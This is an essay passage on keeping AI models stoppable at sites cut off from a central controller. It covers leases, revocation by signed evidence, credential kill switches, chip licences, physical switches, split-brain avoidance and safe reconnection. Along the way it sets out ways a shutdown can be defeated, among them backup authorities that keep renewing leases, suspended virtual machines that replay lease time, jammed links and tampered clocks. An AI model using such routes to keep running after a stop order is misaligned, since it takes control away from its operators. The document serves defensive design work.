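The agents then stay in what Sharma calls a safe halt state until attestation succeeds again.

Even with a working link, a service can briefly keep acting under an old policy until its next epoch check. Sharma calculates that a service performing 500,000 actions an hour could perform about 8,194 in the 59 seconds before that check. For urgent changes, such as a drug withdrawal, the centre can send an emergency reset command that forces an immediate check. If someone blocks that command, the service can continue under the old policy until it reaches the epoch limit, which still applies when the link is down.

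In the six-hour cut, this rule would stop every agent within a minute and keep it stopped for almost the whole outage. It would also stop agents during many brief faults, such as the typical software-caused partition in the Californian network CENIC.

The main weakness, which Sharma admits, is that an attacker who can keep the link down, for example by jamming it, can halt every agent in the affected area. Sharma argues that where safety is critical, halting is strictly preferable to acting on an old policy. That seems right for an agent that recommends chemotherapy doses to a doctor who can look them up elsewhere. It is less convincing for medical monitoring or power grid control, which Sharma also mentions, because stopping can itself hurt people there.

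The evidence for the design is still limited. A model checker found no way for a forbidden action to get through, but it covered only one agent and 324 distinct states. Sharma hasn't yet measured how the system behaves on real hardware. The planned tests include a partition that outlasts an epoch.

Sharma proposes countering the attack by adding redundant paths to the attestation authority, and backup authorities in other places. Redundancy does help against accidents. If each of two connections is down 0.1 per cent of the time, or almost nine hours a year, and their failures are independent, both are down together for about 32 seconds a year. That rises to about 26 minutes if 5 per cent of each connection's downtime has a cause that affects both, such as a digger cutting a shared duct.

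A second connection helps less against an attacker, who can cut it on purpose. Some attacks, such as the DNS poisoning Sharma mentions, don't require touching either cable. If both connections look up the authority under the same name, one false answer disables both. The paper acknowledges that redundant paths reduce the risk without eliminating it, yet its table of threats rates the remaining risk from long partitions as "low". That rating is reasonable for the risk of acting on an old policy, but not for the risk of someone halting a hospital's agents.

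Backup authorities also make a model harder to stop. If any of three authorities can renew a site's lease, a stop order has to reach all three. One that misses the order, perhaps because it is on the site's side of the partition, will keep renewing the lease. The operator can limit this by giving each backup authority a lease of its own, but the model may then run for the combined length of both leases after the order, which is 70 minutes if the site's lease lasts ten minutes and the backup's lasts an hour.

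Redundancy makes total isolation rarer but doesn't change what a site can do once isolated. The operator still has to set the lease length, which determines who gains when someone cuts the link. A short lease helps a saboteur who wants the service down, while a long one helps someone who wants a model that nobody can stop.

### Revocation by signed evidence

An expired lease stops everything it covers, but staff often want to withdraw only one permission. This is harder when agents pass permissions to each other. Suppose a scheduling agent and a billing agent at the example site have both authorised a database agent, which uses a search agent. If staff withdraw the authorisation that the scheduling agent gave, the database agent should keep working for billing. A system that stops everything downstream of the withdrawn permission would shut down both the database agent and the search agent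 unnecessarily.

Liu, Yu and Jiang (2026), in *VERA*, define the right set of agents to stop. They draw the permissions as a graph, G, in which each edge is one agent's authorisation of another. Reach(G) is the set of agents that some chain of permissions connects to a trusted starting point. Withdrawing edge e should stop exactly

reach(G) \ reach(G without e)

which means the agents that had authority before and have no remaining chain afterwards. In 320 replayed withdrawals where a shared agent had a second source of authority, VERA's rule kept that agent running every time, and the downstream rule stopped it every time.

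When staff withdraw several permissions together, the software needs to calculate the effect of all the withdrawals jointly. For example, the database agent should stop if staff withdraw both the scheduling and the billing permission. Withdrawing either one alone stops no agents, so software that handles each withdrawal separately and combines the results won't stop any either. In tests on random graphs, this shortcut missed at least one agent about 21 per cent of the time.

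A site can do all of this offline because every permission and withdrawal is signed, as policy bundles are. Each new version of the withdrawal log also includes a count and a hash of its history, so nobody can pass off an older log as the latest. A withdrawal could therefore arrive by any route, and the site could still work out which agents to stop.

Liu and colleagues state that their result is exact only when the site has already received the withdrawal of an agent's authority. They leave delayed or suppressed withdrawals to whatever system delivers them, and suggest that such a system budget for v × (TTL + δ) unauthorised operations, where v is the agent's rate of operations, TTL is how long the site trusts its stored evidence, and δ is the delivery delay. An agent that makes two tool calls a second, with evidence that lasts ten minutes and a five-second delay, could make 1,210 calls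 after losing its authority. If the evidence never expires and a six-hour network partition delays the withdrawal, the agent could make 43,200 calls.

A signed log can prove that a withdrawal happened, but not that none has happened since the log was last updated. The site therefore also needs a recent signed statement that the log is complete, with a limit on how long it may rely on that statement. This is another lease, but a more precise one, because the site can stop individual agents when a withdrawal arrives.

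### Cached decisions

Many systems already contain unplanned leases, because they check with a central service whether an action is allowed and then reuse the answer for a while. *Subjects, Not Authors* (Lee and Lee, 2026) measured the effect on a testbed for software that companies use to exchange data under contract, by revoking an agreement and counting how many more actions the client allowed.

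| How the client decides | Delay added per tool call | First refusal after revocation | Actions allowed after revocation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asks every time | 20.4 milliseconds | 0.034 seconds | 0 |
| Reuses answers for 5 seconds | 0.04 milliseconds | About 5 seconds | 99 |
| Reuses answers for 30 seconds | Not reported | 30 seconds | 591 |

Checking permission at every step adds about a second to a 50-step plan, so engineers have a good reason to cache the answers. The client in this test made roughly 20 decisions a second. At that rate, a cache that lasted through a six-hour disconnection would allow about 430,000 actions after the permission was revoked.

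When the central service is unreachable, a client with a cache continues to allow actions until its stored answers expire. After that, the outcome depends on how the client handles a request that gets no reply. If it treats a missing reply as permission, it will keep allowing actions for as long as the outage lasts, even though the stored answers have expired.

Lee and Lee also tried a client that looked up the agreement before each action but not the separate register of revocations. It allowed 439 actions in 30 seconds and refused none. A lease server could have the same fault. If it checks only that a site is a genuine customer, and not whether staff have ordered a stop, it will renew the lease of a model they believe is shutting down.

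### Blocking an agent's credentials

Operators can also leave an agent running but block its access to the model it depends on. MuleSoft, which Salesforce owns, sells Agent Kill Switch for this purpose. MuleSoft's *Detect and Contain Rogue Agents* explains that each agent carries a signed token stating its identity and reaches its model through gateways called model proxies. A detector flags odd behaviour, and a person reviews it in a central console. If the reviewer quarantines the agent, every proxy with the kill switch installed refuses requests carrying that agent's identity.

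According to MuleSoft's launch announcement, staff can stop a single request, a conversation, one agent or a whole customer account, and can undo the stop with one command. The company also promises to revoke the agent's tokens, so that the stop holds "even if the agent tries to evade it".

That promise is plausible while the site is connected. The feature runs only on gateways that customers manage themselves, so the proxy at a disconnected site could be in the same building as the agent. But the quarantine decision comes from the console. A proxy that hasn't received the decision has no basis for blocking the agent, and MuleSoft's instructions don't cover this case. The policy has an optional list of blocked agents, which might help if staff at the site can edit it without the console.

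Expiring tokens provide a fallback. If tokens last an hour and only the centre issues them, a cut-off agent loses access within an hour even if no one orders it. Okta, which sells identity software, describes its kill switch for agents as a way to stop them from obtaining new tokens. However, an operator who wants the site to survive long outages will probably install a local login service. That service may keep issuing tokens to an agent the centre has blocked, unless it also has a lease.

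Unlike the other methods here, credential blocking can take effect at the outside service the agent is using. If the site has lost its link to the centre but can still reach a bank's payment service over the internet, staff at the centre can ask the bank to cancel the agent's password. The next payment then fails, even though no message has reached the site. This works for any outside service that both the agent and the centre can reach. It doesn't work for tools inside the building, such as a local database or a machine on a factory floor, so the operator should give those the shortest leases.

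### Licences built into chips

All these methods rely on software at the site to check a date, a log or a token, and someone who controls the machines may be able to remove the check. *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), from the US think tank Center for a New American Security, proposes putting the check in the hardware. A security module on each AI chip would require an operating licence, which the manufacturer or a regulator would renew periodically. Without a current licence, the chip wouldn't run any model, including an open-weight one the owner had downloaded elsewhere.

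*Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (Petrie, 2024) describes a licensing scheme that might need only a firmware update. Each licence is a small signed file that names one chip, has a serial number and allows a certain number of clock cycles. The chip checks the signature, rejects any serial number it has already used, and counts down the cycles as it runs. At zero, it halts and checks for another licence. Petrie's sample licence allows 10¹⁵ cycles, which is about a week at 1.7 billion cycles a second.

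Firmware is open to physical tampering, so Petrie's 2025 design spreads thousands of small security blocks through the chip. Each block controls an essential operation, such as routing data, and allows it to run only while the block has allowance left. An attacker would have to disable most of the blocks without damaging the circuits around them. Petrie estimates that 10,000 blocks would take up about 0.5 per cent of an Nvidia H100.

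The allowance starts at zero whenever the chip powers on, and each new licence must be issued in response to a random number that the block has just created. A one-minute power cut while the site is disconnected would therefore leave all 64 GPUs useless until someone carried the numbers out and the licences back. For such emergencies, Petrie suggests using satellite links or physically transporting a storage device, and making licences last for days to allow time to restore contact.

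The 2025 design also counts operations instead of hours, so it doesn't need a trustworthy clock, but it sets no deadline. An allowance that covers one day at full load lasts four days at quarter load, so staff at the centre can't calculate when a site that has lost contact must have stopped. Counting clock cycles is closer to measuring time, although a licence still lasts twice as long on a chip running at half speed. Owners could also save up licences, so Petrie would require proof that a chip has used its old ones before it gets more.

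Chip licences are therefore a poor substitute for a ten-minute lease. Petrie designed the blocks mainly to prevent the unauthorised use of 10,000 chips or more. A licence that lasts for days works well for that purpose, but it does little about one misbehaving model on 64 GPUs. It also can't stop that model without stopping every other program on the same chips, including a guard model, although Petrie suggests that later versions could license particular weights.

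NVIDIA's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* opposes hardware kill switches altogether, arguing that they create a single point of failure. Petrie's own list of attacks supports part of this argument. Someone who stole the signing keys could license any chip, and someone who destroyed every copy of the keys could permanently disable all the chips. Petrie would reduce the danger by backing up the keys in several places, using different keys for different batches of chips and requiring several parties to approve each licence. Even so, a mistake by the licensing body could shut down hospitals and banks that had done nothing wrong.

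CNAS acknowledges that existing security features can't withstand a well-funded attacker who has physical access to the chip. In January 2024 it estimated that leading firms would need 18 months to four years to build adequate protection. Even then, older chips would remain in use for years.

In the United States, Congress has focused on where chips are rather than whether they may run. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the Chip Security Act on 26 March 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026). The bill would require exporters to be able to detect when advanced chips have gone to forbidden destinations. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists inspections, company statements and location signals as possible methods. In mid-November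 the bill could still be added to the annual defence bill, and Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, expected the final text in December.

The proposed Chip Security Act wouldn't create an operating licence. *The Chip Security Act*, by CAIS Action Fund, which supports the bill, quotes a clause stating that nothing in the bill requires a mechanism "such as a kill switch". Opponents worry about later measures. Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* describes a provision under which the government would study further mechanisms, possibly including a kill switch.

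A different bill would let the Department of Homeland Security directly order developers to throttle or shut down models that cost at least $100 million to train, with fines of up to $20 million a day, according to *Kill switches for most powerful AI models proposed by Bipartisan bill* (James, 2026). A developer could be unable to carry out such an order at disconnected sites. Leases would at least let the developer give a time by which every copy would be off.

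### Trusting the site's clock

A time-based lease depends on a timer, and even a timer that nobody can set back may fail inside a virtual machine. An administrator can suspend the machine when the lease has a minute left and resume it five hours later. The timer may have stopped too, so the model gets its last minute long after the centre started treating it as off. Repeatedly restoring a saved copy of the whole machine is worse, because the model gets that minute again each time.

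The timer should therefore run outside the machine it controls, for example in a tamper-resistant device with its own battery. It also helps to check several clocks against each other. Petrie suggests this for chips, in a firmware design that would cancel the rest of the licence if the readings disagree.

The operator can limit each lease by the amount of work as well as by time. The example site can produce at most 30 million tokens in ten minutes, so a ten-minute lease could end after ten minutes or 30 million tokens, whichever comes first. If someone freezes the clock, the model still stops when it reaches the token limit. The token meter needs the same protection as the timer, but an attacker has to defeat both to keep the model running.

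Sharma's system instead counters clock attacks by replacing ordinary timestamps with vector clocks, which record how many updates each machine has made or learned about. They show which of two policies came later even if someone has changed the date, so an attacker can't disguise an old policy as a new one. The partition rule still needs a physical clock to measure 60 seconds, although Sharma writes that vector clocks remove the dependence on physical clocks. A vector clock advances only when there is an update, so it can't measure how long a site has gone without contact from the centre.

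### A switch at the site

A disconnected site's copy of the model runs on eight machines in one building, so someone who learns of the stop order by phone, or sees an alarm at the site, can turn them off by hand. Few places can be shut down this simply. Axios points out that there is no single plug to pull for a powerful AI system that runs across many computers.

Cutting the power may not be enough to stop the model. Many sites have batteries that take over within milliseconds, so the switch has to be between the batteries and the machines. Servers often restart automatically when power returns, and the edge software described earlier was built to reload its workloads after such an interruption. If a technician turned the power off and on again, the model could be serving customers a few minutes later. The switch should also cancel the lease and stay off until an authorised person resets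 it with a key.

A sudden power cut can leave an agent's task half done, so a two-stage switch is better than one that cuts the power immediately. The first stage stops new requests and brings agents to a safe stopping point, and the second cuts the power if they haven't stopped after, say, two minutes. The second stage must use its own wiring, because the software that runs the first may have failed. Neither stage should turn off the separate machine that holds the logs.

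The same wiring can enforce a lease when nobody is in the building. A relay in the power supply stays closed only while a small timer device receives valid renewals. When they stop, the relay opens and cuts the power. An operator could build this now, without new chips. It would stop the machines even if an intruder controlled all the software on them, but not if someone at the site rewired the supply. Engineers should test it by letting a lease run out, restoring the building's power, and checking an hour later that the model is still off.

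## Preventing two authorities and reconnecting safely

Leases and switches can ensure that an unreachable model eventually stops. Until it does, two authorities may control the same work, a condition called split-brain. This can happen when the centre treats a silent site as dead and starts a replacement for an agent that is still working. It can also happen when staff at the centre and the site both change the rules during the outage, so that the two sides enforce different policies.

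### How one task runs twice

Suppose an agent has to top up a cooling tank at a customer's factory. The tank holds 2,400 litres and contains 1,500. The agent must add 800 litres, record this in the factory's maintenance database and email the manager. The factory takes commands over the internet, so agents at any of the 20 sites can reach it.

1. At 11:58 am, the centre assigns the task to agent A at the example site.
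2. At noon, the site loses its link to the centre, but A can still reach the factory.
3. At 12:01 pm, A opens the valve and brings the tank to 2,300 litres. Its progress report can't reach the centre.
4. At 12:06, after six minutes of silence, the centre marks A as failed and assigns the task to agent B at another site.
5. B reads the centre's record of the task, which shows no completed steps. It opens the valve, and the tank overflows by 700 litres.
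6. The manager gets two emails, each reporting that an agent added 800 litres.
7. At 6 pm, the link returns and A reports success. The centre already has B's report, so it discards A's as a duplicate and keeps a record of one delivery.

B could have checked the water level first, but that wouldn't help if both agents read the level before either opened the valve.

*An Analysis of Network-Partitioning Failures in Cloud Systems* (Alquraan, Takruri and colleagues, 2018) describes the same sequence in Hadoop MapReduce, a system for processing large datasets. The program in charge of a task lost contact with the resource manager, though both could still reach the other machines. The program finished the task and returned the result. Meanwhile, the resource manager started the task again, so the client got a second result.

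Software that assigns work to AI agents can have similar faults. Orkes Conductor is a workflow engine, which hands out the steps of a job and retries those that fail. Orkes, which sells Conductor, says these steps have been able to include AI agents since September 2026. Jepsen, which tests distributed systems, found that Conductor could run the same task concurrently more often than expected, lose workflows it had accepted, or mark them as completed without running them. Version 5.5.6 fixed the last two faults and a bug that caused some of the unnecessary concurrent attempts.

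The simplest way to avoid a duplicate is not to start agent B, which is how Kubernetes treats the pods in a StatefulSet. Its documentation recommends waiting for a partition to end, and warns that an administrator who force-deletes a pod is asserting that the pod will never contact the others again. Nobody at the centre can know that about a site that has stopped responding. If A has crashed, however, waiting leaves the tank low for up to six hours.

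### What partitions break in practice

Alquraan and colleagues studied 136 failures that partitions caused in 25 widely used systems, including databases, message queues and schedulers.

| Finding | Share of failures |
|---|---|
| Broke one of the system's guarantees or crashed it | 80% |
| Gave the client no error or warning | 90% |
| Left damage that lasted after the partition ended | 21% |
| Could happen when the network isolated a single machine | 88% |
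| Came from a partial partition, in which some machines could still reach both sides | 29% |
| Needed clients to be active on both sides | 36% |

The researchers took 88 failures from public bug trackers, 16 from Jepsen's reports and 32 from their own tests. They left out bugs that developers had marked as minor, and any failure that a crashed machine could also have caused. The 80 per cent is therefore a share of serious, partition-specific failures, and does not measure how often a partition does harm. None of the systems studied served AI models.

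Blocking clients from one side of a partition would not have prevented most of these failures, because 64 per cent needed clients on one side only or none at all. In the tank example, no user did anything after the link broke. Partial partitions, which accounted for 29 per cent of the failures, are also a risk for the example site, because a site that loses the centre can often still reach the internet. *Partial Network Partitioning* (Alkhatib, Udayashankar and colleagues, 2022) later examined such failures in 13 systems and traced them mainly to design flaws.

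### Majority voting

With majority voting, a controller may lead only if it has votes from more than half of all voters, counting those it can't reach. Two separate groups can't both contain more than half, so at most one side of a partition can elect a leader. *NATS 2.12.1* (Kingsbury, 2025) gives the usual arithmetic, in which three voters can tolerate the loss of one and five can tolerate the loss of two. A voter that is cut off from the rest must refuse requests.

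Suppose the only two voters are a controller at the centre and one at the site. A leader needs more than half the votes, which here means both, so neither side has a leader when the link breaks. If the operator lowers the requirement to one vote, both controllers become leaders. The operator needs a third voter, which can be a very small program because it only has to store votes. It should be at a third location, with its own connection to each of the others.

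Adding a third voter can cause repeated changes of leader. Alquraan and colleagues describe a MongoDB database with two copies, A and B, and an arbiter that could reach both after A and B lost contact with each other. B stood for election and won, and the arbiter told A to step down. After A missed three heartbeats from B, it stood for election and won, and the arbiter told B to step down. The leader kept changing until the partition ended, and the database served no requests during each election. The third voter should therefore refuse to hold an election while it can still hear from the current leader.

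A site that has lost every link has only one of the three votes, so it can't elect a leader. Three local voters would let the site keep electing a leader, but the centre could elect one too, and the two leaders could issue conflicting orders. The operator can avoid this by giving the two leaders separate powers. For example, the site's leader could decide which machine runs which copy of the model, while the centre alone decides who may use the model.

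Local voters also need separate network paths. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026) points out that some GPU networks have fewer paths, which cuts costs by 38 to 77 per cent but means one failure can isolate a whole group of GPUs.

Voting also fails if a controller loses a change it has already confirmed. NATS, a messaging system, confirms messages at once but by default writes them to disk only every two minutes. Suppose staff revoke a customer's key, and two of three controllers confirm the change while holding it only in memory. One of the two then loses power and restarts without the revocation. It can now form a majority with the third controller, which never received it, and the key works again. In Kingsbury's tests, one simulated power failure combined with paused processes left NATS in a split-brain that continued after the network had recovered and every node had restarted. Controllers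 should write a revocation to disk before they confirm it.

Changing which machines can vote is risky even on a healthy network. GitHub (2020) reported that during a routine upgrade, its staff added new machines too quickly to ZooKeeper, a service that coordinates other software. The machines elected a second leader, in effect creating a second cluster and disrupting several GitHub services for more than two and a half hours.

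### GitHub's 43-second partition

A vote can go as designed and still cause a long outage. GitHub's *October 21 post-incident analysis* (2018) describes one that began when maintenance work cut the company's main East Coast data centre off from its network hub for 43 seconds.

GitHub used a program called Orchestrator to choose which copy of each database accepted writes. During the cut, the Orchestrator nodes on the West Coast and in an East Coast public cloud formed a majority and selected the West Coast copies. The East Coast databases had already accepted a few seconds of writes that hadn't reached the West Coast. When the link returned, applications began writing to the West Coast, so each coast soon had data that the other lacked.

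| Time since the cut began | Event |
|---|---|
| 43 seconds | The link returns |
| 10 minutes | Engineers find the databases in an unexpected arrangement |
| 27 minutes | They pause some background jobs to protect users' data |
| 12 hours 20 minutes | All the main databases are back on the East Coast |
| 17 hours 32 minutes | The other copies have caught up |
| 24 hours 11 minutes | GitHub finishes the backlog and declares recovery |

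The service was degraded for about 2,000 times as long as the cut lasted. Engineers couldn't switch back to the East Coast without losing more than 30 minutes of West Coast writes, but East Coast applications were too slow when every write had to cross the country. The engineers accepted a longer outage to protect the data, and restored several terabytes from backups. Few East Coast writes were stranded (954 in one of the busiest databases), but GitHub was still reconciling them by hand nine days later.

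GitHub said that Orchestrator had behaved as configured, and it changed the configuration to prevent moves between regions. Waiting one minute before the move would probably also have prevented the incident. An AI operator can usually wait much longer before replacing an agent, and many partitions would end within ten minutes.

### Fencing tokens

After a vote replaces a leader, the old leader may not have received the result. Fifteen of the systems that Alquraan and colleagues studied used majority voting, yet 40 per cent of all the failures involved leader election, and more than half of those came from an old leader overlapping with a new one.

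A fencing token lets the receiver of an order refuse the old leader. Using the numbers from Kleppmann (2016), in *How to do distributed locking*, it could work like this at the factory:

1. The centre gives agent A the task, with token 33.
2. The link breaks. The centre waits until A's lease must have ended, then gives the task to agent B with token 34.
3. B sends token 34 to the maintenance database, which stores it as the highest number so far.
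4. A sends a write with token 33. The database refuses it because 33 is lower than 34.

B should register its token before it reads anything, or A could change a record just after B had read it.

A's lease had already ended, so a correct agent would have stopped by itself. But a program can freeze for minutes at any point, including between checking its lease and sending its write, and a write can sit in the network until after the lease ends. Kleppmann explains that checking the lease again just before the write can't solve the problem, so the database has to do the checking. The etcd project, whose database Kubernetes normally uses to store its data, gives the same advice to people who use its leases as locks. After testing etcd in 2020, Jepsen concluded that when messages may be arbitrarily late, its locks "can not" guarantee that only one program acts at a time.

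In October 2025, new connections to DynamoDB, an Amazon database service, failed in one region for almost three hours after an old plan overwrote a newer one. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* explains that three independent programs applied plans for DynamoDB's network addresses. Each program checked only once, before it started, that its plan was newer than the current one. One program ran unusually slowly, and by the time it reached DynamoDB's main address, another program had applied a much newer plan. The slow program overwrote it. A clean-up job then deleted the old plan, which left the address empty until staff repaired it by hand. If the address service had compared plan numbers at every write, it would have rejected the old plan.

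Tokens have to come from a single source, because if two controllers each issued a token 34, the database would accept writes from both holders. A disconnected site therefore can't issue tokens for anything it shares with the centre. A database can reject token 33 only if it has already received token 34. If the maintenance database were inside the disconnected site, B couldn't reach it, and A could keep writing there for all six hours.

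Fencing blocks late orders from an old holder, but it can't undo what that holder has already done or stop the new holder from repeating it. A opened the valve at 12:01, before token 34 existed, so a valve that checked tokens would have accepted A's command and then B's.

The command "fill to 2,300 litres" would avoid the flood that "add 800 litres" causes, because sending it a second time would add no more water. For email, both agents can label the message "task 512, step 3", and a shared mail server can drop the second copy. The label must come from the task, not the text, because two runs of a language model would probably word the email differently. If A and B use different mail servers, the manager gets both messages.

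Kleppmann treats a duplicate email as a minor inconvenience and a wrong drug dose as a serious failure. This distinction is a good basis for deciding what a replacement agent may do. If agent B replaces agent A, B can resend an email, but it should not repeat a dose, or open a valve that accepts only "add 800 litres", until the centre has A's records or a person has looked at the tank.

### Merging safety settings

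The system needs a rule for combining conflicting policies when the link returns. A common rule for ordinary data is to keep the latest write, but Alquraan and colleagues found that such rules can destroy data that most of the machines had stored. For safety settings, the rule could restore access that staff had withdrawn. Suppose the centre revokes a customer's access at 1:30 pm, and at 3 pm someone at the disconnected site corrects the customer's phone number. The site's record is still marked "active" and has the later time, so it replaces the revocation.

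Three other rules avoid this:

- The combined list of revocations contains every revocation from either side.
- Where two policies differ, the stricter setting applies.
- Only the centre can restore a permission, and only while it is in contact with the site.

| Setting at 6 pm | Centre | Site | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revoked keys | 12, 40 | 40, 77 | 12, 40, 77 |
| Block as weapons-related above a score of | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
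| Block as fraud above a score of | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Tools that agents may use | Search, code, email | Search, code | Search, code |

Neither side had the stricter policy overall, so the software has to compare each setting separately.

Combining revocations is a union of sets, and choosing the stricter of two thresholds is a minimum. For sets A and B and thresholds a and b:

A ∪ B = B ∪ A and A ∪ A = A

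min(a, b) = min(b, a) and min(a, a) = a

The order, repetition and grouping of messages therefore don't affect the final list, so three sites that exchange lists in pairs all end up with the same one. *Optimized Disaster Recovery for Distributed Storage Systems* (2026) uses this property of unions to show that two nodes agree after one exchange of everything they have stored. Stopping halfway is also safe because each message can only remove permissions, so a site that has received half the messages is at least as strict as before.

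Restoring a permission is different because the order of the messages matters. Suppose staff revoke a key at 1 pm, restore it at 3 pm and revoke it again at 5 pm. The customer should end up blocked, but will have access if the 3 pm message arrives last. A disconnected site can't tell whether a later revocation exists, so it shouldn't act on a restoration that arrives on a USB drive, even one with a valid signature. The safest method is to leave the old key on the revocation list permanently and have the centre issue a new one. A customer blocked by mistake then has to wait until the link returns.

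The "stricter wins" rule should apply only between the centre's policy and restrictions that the site has added. If the site has two versions of the centre's policy, it should use the one with the higher version number, because otherwise the centre could never relax its policy. With two guard models, neither may be stricter overall, because each blocks things that the other allows. The site can run both and block whatever either one blocks, but this will cause more false alarms.

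Someone who takes over one site could also revoke every customer's access there, and the union of the sites' revocations would spread this to the other 19 sites. The centre could automatically accept up to, say, ten revocations from a site and have a person review any larger batch.

### How reconnecting can undo a local fix

Edge software often follows the opposite rule, in which the centre's settings always override local ones. Alibaba Cloud's tool for emergency changes, edgeadm, shows the danger of this. On an offline node, it can edit Kubernetes pods, ConfigMaps (which hold settings) and Secrets (which hold passwords and keys).

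Suppose the site's staff notice a wave of scam requests, and a technician uses edgeadm to lower the fraud threshold in the filter's ConfigMap from 0.5 to 0.3. According to Alibaba Cloud, each edit affects only one node, so the technician has to repeat it on all eight. The tool restarts the pod the technician names, but the technician must restart any other pods on that node that use the same settings. If the technician misses a node, about an eighth of the traffic will still be filtered using the old threshold.

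At 6 pm the link returns, and the centre's value of 0.5 overwrites the technician's 0.3. The scammers can then resume, just when everyone thinks the emergency is over. Likewise, if the technician replaced a stolen password, the stolen one comes back unless someone has also changed it at the centre.

This behaviour is deliberate and makes sense for most software. Xinsheng explains that users manage edge machines through the cloud, so a node should take the cloud's latest data after an outage. Alibaba Cloud tells customers to make permanent changes in the cloud. If the site has a working phone, the technician can ask staff at the centre to make the same change before the link returns.

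A more reliable method is to keep local restrictions in a separate file that the centre's software doesn't overwrite. The filter program reads both this file and the signed policy bundle, and applies the stricter value of each setting. The technician can tighten the filter without the operator's private key, but can't loosen it. After reviewing a restriction, staff at the centre can remove it with a signed message that names it.

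### The order of reconnection

When the link returns, the site should keep its outage restrictions and go through five steps:

1. **Revocations.** The two sides exchange revoked keys, stop orders and lists of agents' tasks. Any agent whose task now has a higher token elsewhere stops. This takes seconds.
2. **Policy.** The site combines the centre's latest bundle with its own restrictions, runs its test prompts and switches over. If the bundle needs a new guard model of 3.4 gigabytes, the download takes about four and a half minutes at 100 megabits per second.
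3. **Logs.** The site uploads its stored records, alarms first. If the centre finds misuse, it sends more revocations.
4. **Quotas.** The centre adds the site's usage to the totals from the other 19 sites and only then gives the site new shares.
5. **Full service.** The site turns its tools back on in stages, with payments last.

The first two steps only remove permissions, so the site is no less safe if the link fails again partway through. The last two add permissions and depend on what the logs contain. If the centre renewed quotas before it had the logs, a customer who had already used this hour's tokens at the site could get them again. Before step 4, someone should cancel any old Kubernetes deletion orders for pods that the operator wants to keep.

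The site shouldn't automatically run everything that queued up during the outage. After an outage, GitHub had more than five million notifications to other companies' systems and 80,000 website builds waiting. While processing them, it dropped about 200,000 notifications that had passed an internal time limit, and engineers had to pause the queue and extend the limit. An AI operator should show expired actions to a person instead of dropping them silently, and recheck the rest before running them.

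Many machines reconnecting at once can also overload the centre. After Amazon repaired DynamoDB's address, the system that manages its rented servers had to renew leases with a huge number of machines. The renewals took so long that they timed out, and each failure added another attempt to the queue. Engineers took about three hours to restore all the leases, partly by limiting new work. If all 20 sites lose the centre together, each should wait a random time before uploading its logs. Revocations and stop orders should have their own queue so that they never wait behind the logs.

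## Deciding whether a model may run disconnected

An operator has to decide whether a model should run unsupervised at a site before setting up leases, quota shares and a reconnection procedure there. The decision depends mostly on how capable the model is, what it can act on, how long the site may be cut off, and who on site has the authority to stop the model.

### What the decision depends on

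A model's capability limits how much harm one user can do with it, and the developer's precautions are a useful guide to that risk. For example, a site that ran Fable 5 without its classifiers would be offering something Anthropic chose not to offer the public. A site shouldn't run a model like that if the operator can't install equivalent filters there and keep them up to date.

A model's access to tools can matter more than its capability. A mediocre agent with the password to a payment service can empty an account, so it can do more harm than a brilliant model that can only search repair manuals. Fixed caps limit the loss however long the outage lasts. If the example site has 5,000 customers and a cap of $100 each, thieves can take at most $500,000.

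The length of the outage and the authority of local staff determine how long a model could run after it should have stopped. In an empty building, the limit is the length of the lease plus the time needed to finish current work, which comes to a little over nine hours for chat under the leases described earlier. A technician with an off switch, a working phone and written permission to act might reduce that to 15 minutes.

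The operator should let the model run offline only if it would accept the worst harm the model could plausibly do in that time. For the kinds of model discussed so far, the decisions might look like this:

| Model | Worst plausible harm | What to do when contact ends |
|---|---|---|
| Furnace sensor | A missed alarm | Keep running indefinitely |
| Manual search for 30 employees | A bad repair | Keep running for weeks |
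| Public chatbot | Scams, and rarely help with a serious attack | Keep running for hours, with a local filter and a lease |
| Agent that makes payments | Theft | Drop the payment tool within minutes and keep the chat |
| Model that could substantially help someone build a biological weapon | Mass deaths | Switch to a weaker model at once |

Switching to a weaker model is often better than stopping. In the earlier invented figures, severe misuse accounts for 9 of the 9.45 cents of expected harm per unchecked reply. If a weaker model caused a tenth as much severe harm, the total would fall to 1.35 cents. Running that model would be worthwhile even if the filter failed completely, as long as its replies were worth more than 1.35 cents each.

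### Temporary partitions and isolated networks

Some networks never connect to the outside world, including many that handle military secrets. They are in one respect easier to control than other disconnected sites, because the operator can put the central controller inside the network. Stop orders, new limits and key revocations then reach the model normally, and logs reach someone who can read them. If the network covers several buildings, a partition can still separate one building from the controller, and that building then needs the same leases and quota shares as any other disconnected site.

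An isolated network needs a different design from a site that is only temporarily cut off. If an isolated network depends on a nine-hour lease from an outside controller, the model will stop on the first day and never restart. Giving a temporarily disconnected site its own full controller risks split-brain every time the link breaks.

A controller inside the isolated network still needs updates to cover new attacks, and someone has to carry those updates in, usually after security checks. Sangfor's filter needed an update about every four days, so a network with monthly deliveries would be about seven updates behind just before each delivery. That delay may be acceptable when every user has a security clearance and a supervisor, though a cleared user can still misuse a model.

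Running a model disconnected also changes who controls it. The people who run the isolated network can stop the model, but the developer can't, and may not know what it is doing. In 2026, the US government and two AI developers disagreed about whether this is a safeguard or a danger.

### The shutdown of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

At 5:21 pm Eastern time on 12 June 2026, Anthropic received a US export control directive ordering it to suspend access to its two most advanced models for all foreign nationals, including Anthropic employees, inside or outside the United States. To be sure of complying, Anthropic disabled both models for every customer. *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (Willison, 2026) quotes the company's account. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the Commerce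 Department had sent the directive.

Anthropic understood that the government was worried about a way around Fable 5's safeguards. The company had seen a demonstration that found a few minor, already known software flaws, and it said other public models could find them too.

Willison ran a script that sent Fable 5 a greeting about once a minute. The requests started failing at 9:59 pm, 4 hours and 38 minutes after the directive arrived, and returned an error with instructions to switch to Opus 4.8. Other customers may have lost access at slightly different times, and Anthropic's staff presumably spent some of the delay deciding what to do. The models were still offline on 16 June, according to Techdirt's *Apparently The Real Reason Anthropic's Models Are Offline* (2026). Anthropic later redeployed Fable 5 with a retrained classifier.

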